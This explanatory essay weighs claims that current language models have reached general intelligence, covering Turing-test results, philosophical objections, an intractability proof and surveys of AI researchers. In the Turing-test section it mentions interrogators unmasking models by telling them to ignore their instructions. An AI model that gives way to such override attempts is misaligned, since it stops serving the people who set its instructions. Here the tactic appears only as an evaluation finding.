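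Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They hold that the best LLMs have reached the first two. Their claim about practical reasoning is the least secure, since months later AI agents were still submitting research papers that fell short of the agents' own standard, even though they had time and money left.

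Some people deny the first premise. The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and that the answer to the question in the comment's title is therefore yes in one sense and no in another. But the argument can hold without this premise. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", which could be true even if neither humans nor LLMs had general intelligence.

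The third premise is harder to defend. Abilities tend to go together in people, but nobody has shown that they do in LLMs. A fair standard may therefore have to require separate evidence for some abilities in models that people can reasonably assume in one another.

### A Turing test with 1,023 games

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person.

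Chen and colleagues cite a study of this game, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), by two researchers who were then at their university. It first appeared in March 2025, and *PNAS* published it a year later. Benjamin Bergen, who co-wrote the study, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human.

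The researchers told every LLM to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. Some LLMs also received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
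|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Five minutes is short, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also had a pass rate of at least 50%.

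A perfect imitation of a person should win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so it matched the interrogators' idea of a human better than the humans did. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

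The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at reasoning. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o could write working programs. The win rate is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. Benjamin Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that models won partly by making human mistakes. He adds that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The human witnesses needed no such prompt, but their task was easier because they didn't have to imitate anyone.

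The study is still good evidence that an LLM can sustain an open-ended conversation with someone who is trying to expose it. Interrogators had caught older LLMs more than 90% of the time in the same three-way game. The study supports Chen and colleagues' first tier but provides little evidence for the second, which depends on the exams, proofs and practical work that interrogators rarely asked about.

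### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the second premise as Chen and colleagues use it. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines a machine with a table that lists a suitable reply for every possible conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. It could pass any test that a person takes by typing, but Maudlin holds that only the people who filled in the table would be intelligent.

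Nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, different sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but the rest would still be far too many. Maudlin accepts this but argues that if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, then intelligence can't consist of that behaviour.

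The example refutes the view that intelligence is a set of correct outputs, but it is a weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. The table is unintelligent because it doesn't work anything out when it is asked a question. A real model is far too small to store a reply to every conversation, so it must work out many of its answers somehow, and the dispute is then about whether it does so in the way that intelligence requires. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

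New mathematics is also a problem for the comparison. The people who filled in the table would have had to know the answers or write them down by luck. Nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude produced one, so whatever intelligence went into finding it can't all have belonged to earlier authors.

### Known origins as evidence

Maudlin's better argument is that what we can infer from behaviour depends on what we know about its source. A shopper in a grocery store can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that someone has been putting excellent fakes on the shelves, a glance is no longer enough, even though the apple looks the same. Similarly, it matters whether an answer came from a human brain without a phone or from a machine that engineers trained on human answers. He argues that taking this into account is ordinary reasoning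 about evidence, not a bias in favour of humans.

A good answer is weaker evidence of understanding when the candidate is more likely to give one without understanding. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the test there is an even chance that the candidate understands the law, and that a candidate who understands it has a 90% chance of giving a good answer. If a person who doesn't understand it has a 1% chance of bluffing successfully, a good answer raises the probability of understanding to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 99%. A model that has read thousands of similar answers might have a 50% chance of giving a good one without understanding, in which case a good answer raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

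The same calculation shows that this argument is weaker against tests with unfamiliar problems. If a new problem has no close match in the training data, the model's chance of answering well without understanding might fall to 2%, and a good answer would again raise the probability that it understands to 98%. Knowing where LLMs come from is therefore a reason to discount exams that the model may have seen and to prefer tests with unfamiliar problems.

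Maudlin would not accept that conclusion. When another commenter asked whether any level of performance could persuade him, he answered that output alone could not. He attributes intelligence to other people because he thinks they do something similar to what he does, and he admits that nobody yet understands how humans do it. This makes his standard hard to apply, because someone who doesn't know how the human process works can't say which differences in origin and material matter.

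### Similar outputs, different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a reply in *Nature* that relies less on origins. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good performance on tests with the flexible ability that "general intelligence" originally meant. They compare the mistake to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without reference to what happens in the mind. Later psychologists found that very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

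Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that included people from those that didn't, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see the same pattern in the news-rating study by Loru and colleagues, where models agreed with experts about which sites were reliable but appeared to use different criteria.

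They are right that agreement on one task is weak evidence about process. But the usual reason for denying that pigeons understand photographs as humans do is that pigeons fail at so many related tasks, which is also a fact about behaviour. The example therefore supports testing a wider range of behaviour, including behaviour under changed conditions, rather than ignoring behaviour. A different process is a reason to expect different failures, and if those failures never appeared, it would be hard to explain why the difference mattered.

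Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. They also discount the solutions to Erdős's problems, partly on the grounds that some had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That explanation can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove later in the year. Their point about human guidance fits that proof better, because a mathematician chose the problem and much of the approach.

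#### "Only one is a black box"

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that comparing people and LLMs by their outputs treats both as black boxes, though only the human mind is one. People designed LLMs and know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation of token prediction. Because this principle already explains what LLMs do, Vannacci sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

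This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour through the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Every working machine has some mechanism, so a full explanation of that mechanism would disqualify the machine however well it reasoned. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but his condition seems to rule out any machine that its builders understand.

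The known principle also explains less than he claims. Developers train a network to predict tokens, but that objective doesn't specify the method the network learns. The researchers who trained a network on Othello moves knew its objective exactly, but they still needed probes and interventions to discover that it kept track of the board. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building LLMs.

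#### Training for the test

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a related objection. He attributes Chen and colleagues' view to functionalism, which he describes as the theory that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that engineers now build LLMs to produce the signs functionalists look for, and that using the same tests to build a system and to judge it is circular.

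The objection is strong when the evidence is conversation. Developers rewarded the first chatbots for answers that people liked, and an answer can please people without being right or thoughtful. The objection is weaker when success doesn't depend on impressing anyone. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because the code either runs or doesn't. A proof in Lean likewise either passes the checker or doesn't. He is more persuasive about work such as consoling a lonely person or studying police brutality, where producing suitable words is only part of the task.

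### Four things that LLMs are said to lack

Chen and colleagues also answer objections that name a particular missing ingredient.

#### Agency

They accept that LLMs don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but argue that such autonomy matters for moral responsibility and isn't required for intelligence. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as giving accurate answers only when asked.

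Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this answer much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in the discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, argues for such a requirement on the grounds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so part of the difficulty is deciding what is worth doing. If the user always decides that, the general intelligence belongs to the user and the system is only a versatile tool.

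The objection combines two abilities: setting ultimate goals and choosing intermediate ones. A consultant who never looks for work but is excellent once hired lacks one kind of initiative, but few people would call them unintelligent. A consultant who can't decide what to do next when a client says "make the shop more profitable" has a much more serious problem. The Oracle comparison is a fair answer to the demand that a system supply its own ultimate goals, but it doesn't address the ability to choose intermediate ones.

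That second ability can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. Astra worked out the unstated goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the agents that tried to write conference papers gave up their most ambitious aims within hours. The lack of ultimate goals may be partly a commercial choice. Another commenter on Leiter Reports points out that companies want predictable products and that researchers have built experimental agents that set their own goals.

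#### Embodiment

Chen and colleagues see anthropocentric bias in the view that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking did not become less intelligent when he had to interact with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The Hawking example shows that a person can use intelligence with very little movement, but not that a mind can develop without a body, because Hawking grew up with full use of his. Conner adds that the serious version of the objection holds that general intelligence depends on acting in an environment and adapting to the result. This doesn't require a human body in particular, since an octopus can do it too.

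Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some of those tasks arguably involve controlling a body, so a disembodied alien might be highly intelligent without meeting the definition. They could fix this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do in their levels of AGI.

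LLMs are the best evidence on whether a mind needs a body to develop. They learned to write programs and prove theorems without one, so those abilities don't depend on having a body. The objection that a mind needs a body remains plausible for abilities that LLMs have acquired slowly or not at all, such as judging how objects fit together in space. For those abilities, it is a prediction about what training on data alone can achieve.

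#### Grounding

Words are grounded if they connect to the things they refer to, as "fire" does for someone who has felt heat. Critics object that LLMs know only how words relate to other words. Chen and colleagues reply that language is itself a powerful way of "compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". They also argue that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

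The commenter Ali Hasan notes that this second answer conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules for manipulating the symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding them, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Unlike Maudlin's table, the rule book can describe a real computation, so pointing out that LLMs compute their answers doesn't refute Searle. A defender of LLMs can reply that the whole system of person and book might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Test scores can't decide between these views, because both sides agree that the answers are good.

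Other versions of the objection lead to predictions. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked current LLMs to draw a possum with some of its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought this was probably because developers had trained the language and image components separately, and expected the problem to disappear in one to three years. If it does, the errors were caused by a particular design.

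Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, gives a more durable example. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model that learns from the opinions will therefore reason about cases like a law student rather than a judge. One reader replied that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The distinction is fair, since a brilliant foreigner who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. Judges' voting records can also reveal something about their hidden reasons. But Leiter's example shows that even an enormous collection of text can systematically omit important facts.

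#### Inefficient learning

Children can learn a concept from a few examples, while developers train LLMs on trillions of words. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took one year.

They are right about chess skill, but their example assumes that intelligence is the level a learner reaches. For Chollet, it is how efficiently the learner reaches that level, so the player who learned faster would be more intelligent. The gap between the amount of language children and LLMs learn from is also much greater than ten to one. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so a model trained on a trillion has had at least 10,000 times as many. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, takes a gap of this size as a sign that babies recognise patterns while LLMs depend on the sheer quantity of data.

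The comparison leaves out that a baby inherits a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while an LLM begins with random weights. It also mixes up two kinds of learning. Training an LLM is extremely inefficient by human standards, but the trained model can learn quickly within a task, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Freschi's objection is strong against training but much weaker against the finished model, although the model doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation.

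### When prior training does not help

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of LLMs, holds that a system shows intelligence when it solves problems that its prior training does not help with. A student who has practised a hundred quadratic equations needs little intelligence to solve another one, but may need a lot to solve a problem that none of the practised methods fits. By this standard, most of the exam results in Chen and colleagues' second tier are not evidence of intelligence.

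Taken literally, the standard would exclude people too, since they always draw on things they have learned when they face a new problem. It makes more sense as a matter of degree, with a success counting for more when the solver's training did less to prepare them for it. This is close to Chollet's view, and it is just as hard to apply while companies keep their training data secret.

Several commenters on Leiter Reports believe that LLMs have a technical limit. In their view, LLMs can interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The difference is clear when there is only one measurement, such as the size of a house. A model that has seen the prices of houses of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates when it estimates the price of a 120-square-metre house, and extrapolates when it estimates the price of a 300-square-metre one.

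With many measurements, the difference nearly disappears. Suppose a model has seen ten random examples. The chance that an eleventh falls between the smallest and largest of them on one measurement is 9/11, or 82%. If each example has 100 independent measurements, the chance that the eleventh falls within the range on all of them is (9/11)^100, or about two in a billion. More examples help, but the number needed to surround a typical new case grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Text and images have thousands of measurements, so almost every new input lies outside the examples in this sense.

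A commenter who made this point on Leiter Reports cited a paper that LeCun had co-written. The paper doesn't refute LeCun's view of intelligence, but it does mean that "LLMs only interpolate" is either false or needs a better definition of interpolation. A useful definition would have to be based on how much the method used to solve a new problem differs from methods in the training data.

### A claimed proof of intractability

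These critics all accept that LLMs behave impressively but dispute what follows from it. In 2024, a group of cognitive and computer scientists made a more radical claim. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, argues that training a system on examples of human behaviour cannot in practice produce human-like intelligence, because the problem is computationally intractable. It concludes that any systems built in the near future would be at best decoys.

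A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If each extra bit of input doubles the time, 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10^30.

Van Rooij's team imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal conditions for building a human-like AI. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a human did in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy:

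chance that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours suitable in s. If 10 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 10% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do a little better. The required margin, ε(n), can shrink as the size n of the situations grows, though not too quickly. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

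The proof compares her task with a problem that computer scientists already considered intractable. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of zeros and ones with one extra bit. Either some short program predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would indicate the second. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

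Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The last step works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. But she needs a method that learns from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure and fail completely on the abstract examples, in which case it would not solve the intractable problem.

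Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that no one can train a computer to classify those photographs. But researchers trained one to do this in 2012, using a type of network whose design suited images. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task.

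According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network design. So the theorem is a reason not to expect a method that can learn everything, but it doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned.

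Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results can't be predicted from examples. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and if the training data include the written steps, learning may be much easier. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and a valid proof on either side would first need a precise definition of "human-like".

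### What agreement on the facts would settle

Several of these disputes contain a question that research could answer and another that it could not.

| Dispute | Research could show | People could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Whether a model's methods carry over to new kinds of problem | Whether a method unlike any human one can count as intelligence |
| Agency | How well a system chooses intermediate goals over weeks of work | Whether it also needs ultimate goals of its own |
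| Embodiment | Which abilities never develop without a body | Whether controlling a body is a cognitive ability |
| Grounding | Which facts about the world the training data omit | Whether a system that only computes can understand words |
| Learning | How much data and practice a system needs for a new skill | Whether slow learning means less intelligence or only more expense |
| Intractability | Whether human behaviour has enough structure for a learner to exploit | Little, once "human-like" has a precise definition |

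The right-hand column contains different kinds of disagreement. People who disagree about whether controlling a body is cognitive mostly use the word "cognitive" differently, and they could still predict exactly the same behaviour from a machine. Whether a system that computes can understand anything is a substantive question in the philosophy of mind, and those who disagree about it don't think they are merely using words differently.

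It is also unclear what the intelligent thing would be. A commenter on Leiter Reports points out that people speak of "an LLM" as if it were one individual, although the same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once. The intelligent thing could be the weights, a single conversation, or the model together with its harness and notes. The choice affects whether we judge it intelligent, because only the last could retain anything from earlier conversations. Engineers can describe every part of the system without deciding which part, if any, corresponds to a person.

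## What experts believe, and why insiders and outside critics differ

Surveys of AI researchers show how common different views of AGI are, but their questions differ. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that AGI doesn't exist yet, that scaling up today's methods won't produce it, and that it will arrive by 2040 by some other route.

### Does AGI exist already?

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. They answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Astra's launch. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

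That is only 23 people. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, giving a range of 14% to 30%. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 20 people said that current methods were sufficient for AGI, so at least three of the 23 who thought AGI had arrived did not say this. They may have understood AGI differently in each question.

In the same survey, 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have said both, so researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily expect a long wait.

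### Will current methods produce it?

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, and took this as support for LeCun. But the question covered all current approaches to AI, not just LLMs, and did not address whether LLMs already have a partial form of AGI.

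The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so a percentage from one topic may not represent all 475.

AAAI published its survey results in March 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems as scaling up a current approach, while others may have seen it as a new approach. The later successes of reasoning models therefore don't show that the majority was wrong, but they do make its answer a poor guide to what researchers think now.

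In another survey of AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) covered a month later, 51% said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. This result is compatible with the earlier survey's, despite the apparent conflict, because the question allowed for any method and any date.

### When will it arrive?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

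Survey respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. In 2016 the typical answer was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers don't know why. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing "tasks" than working as a surgeon or a judge. A similar gap appeared in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

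The wording therefore matters far more than the five-year change since 2023. The trend from 2016 is easier to interpret because AI Impacts tracked the same milestone, though it drew a new sample each time.

Selection could bias the dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its participants.

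The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the round's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

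The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though people often quote that date without the assumption. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall, so the even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065. These combined figures are approximate because group medians may not multiply exactly as one person's probabilities would.

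| Survey | Respondents | Date of answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Does AGI exist? | 22% said yes |
| AAAI | 475 people, mostly academics | Published March 2025 | Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | About 76% thought it unlikely |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2042 |
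| AI Impacts | Same survey | December 2024 | When could machines do every occupation? | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 2050, if before 2100 |

Only the first row is about present systems, and it has the smallest sample. None of these surveys asked whether current LLMs show early signs of general intelligence. All of them predate the Riemann proof, and only the Cybernews survey came after Astra.

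### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used those words to close a press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

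A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to R&D World (2026), he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in the year, before Astra existed, that AGI had been achieved. By that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman had said at about the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". Neither man explained what measurement had changed by September.

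The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined their claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The society said that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so it assessed Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

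The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. If one model can prove theorems and another can run an office, that doesn't show that either can do both.

As evidence, Brockman emphasised Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and its speed at using a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. But by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench. These may be excellent results for a machine, but they don't show that Astra can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, the standard Brockman had described in the spring.

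Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) asked two Australian researchers to respond. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no examples, which makes his prediction harder to check. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

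Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no stable definition, we can't confidently say whether Astra has achieved AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Insiders with doubts and outsiders without them

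AI company insiders and academics are each divided over AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that current systems still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Vinyals would probably have called the same models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that the best models solve hard mathematics yet struggle with "some very dumb problems".

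On the other side, four academics wrote the *Nature* comment that declared human-level intelligence already here. Some people fit neither camp. Marcus is a retired professor, but he built an AI company and sold it to Uber. Norvig, who works at Google, argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, then contributed to the AGI chapter of the AAAI report that contained the sceptical survey result.

Insiders and outsiders still differ on average. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thinks AGI is possible within five years, whereas the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the gap must come from the panel's demanding definition. People have proposed at least four explanations for the rest.

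### Access to better models

People inside AI companies use models that nobody else has seen, and they use the strongest released models all day. If those models are much better, insiders may simply be better informed.

There is some evidence that people move toward insiders' views after gaining inside access. Lee and Eldan at Microsoft were both sceptical about GPT-4 until they spent time with it, months before the public could. METR's researchers found more acceleration than they had expected when Anthropic let them examine its internal data in 2026.

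However, access can't explain a disagreement that continues after everyone can use the same model. Marcus and Bubeck disagreed about GPT-4 in March 2023, and its public release didn't settle their disagreement. Goertzel tried Astra and still found it lacking. Vinyals presumably has as much access to Google's models as anyone.

Daily use can also mislead. The programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Someone who works with a model every day learns which requests succeed and stops making the ones that fail, so the model may seem more capable than it is. A critic who spends an afternoon looking for absurd mistakes gets the opposite impression.

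Researchers could measure the effect of access by recruiting a hundred sceptics and a hundred enthusiasts, giving a random half of each group three months with an unreleased model, and asking everyone for the same forecasts before and after. If access were the main reason the two groups disagree, the forecasts of the people who received it would end up closer together.

### Money and reputation

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a simpler explanation. He told Fortune that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". OpenAI sells access to its models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so both profit when customers and investors believe AGI is here.

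Critics have interests too. LeCun is developing an alternative to LLMs at AMI Labs. Marcus says he has been writing about these weaknesses since 1998, and it would be embarrassing for him to have been wrong all that time. Academics generally can't afford to train the largest models, as AAAI's report acknowledges, so they have a reason to hope that scale isn't all that matters.

All these interests are real, but having an interest in a conclusion doesn't show that the interest caused the belief. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to join a company trying to build it, so job and opinion would be linked even if nobody's salary had influenced their judgement. Following the same researchers as they join and leave companies would help to separate the two explanations.

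Departures from AI companies already provide a little evidence on whether self-interest explains insiders' views. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September and spoke of fears that humanity might disappear before the end of the decade. Protecting his job can't be the reason he takes powerful AI seriously. AAAI's report also questions whether companies benefit from telling people that their product could end humanity.

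Superforecasters are a better check, because their success depends on accurate predictions and most of them don't build AI for a living. If money were the main reason AI experts expect AGI, superforecasters should be more sceptical, but their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. This suggests that financial interest doesn't account for most of the experts' expectations. It could still strongly influence the heads of AI companies, who are more optimistic than both groups and have the most to gain.

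### Different training

Marcus thinks that anyone who studies LLMs systematically, "especially if they have a background in cognitive science", will notice that the models do stupid things all the time. Cognitive scientists learn to ask whether a correct answer came from the ability they meant to test, while engineers are more used to asking whether a system works and whether the next version works better.

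Marcus and Brockman also have different views of the mind. Brockman expects one kind of model to handle speech, images and text with small adjustments. Marcus holds that the mind has several parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. When a model lacks an ability, people who share Brockman's view will tend to think the next model could gain it, while those who share Marcus's will suspect that a part is missing.

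The AAAI survey offers slight evidence that such backgrounds matter. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit rules and logic. People with that view would naturally doubt that scaling up neural networks is enough.

But a researcher's field doesn't determine their verdict. The psychologists Ullman and Kosinski reported very different results from theory-of-mind puzzles, though for different models. A philosopher and a linguist helped write the *Nature* comment. To test the explanation properly, a survey would have to compare researchers from different fields who use the same models and have similar jobs. The surveys above didn't report such a comparison.

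### Which mistake would be worse?

Two people who agree on the evidence may also disagree about when to speak up. Suppose that both think there is a 50% chance that a model has general intelligence. One believes that overlooking it would be four times as harmful as announcing it wrongly, and the other believes the reverse. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, M the harm of missing a true one and F the harm of making a false one. Speaking up does less expected harm when:

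p > F / (F + M)

The first person's threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the second person's is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If both are 50% confident, the first makes an announcement and the second calls it hype.

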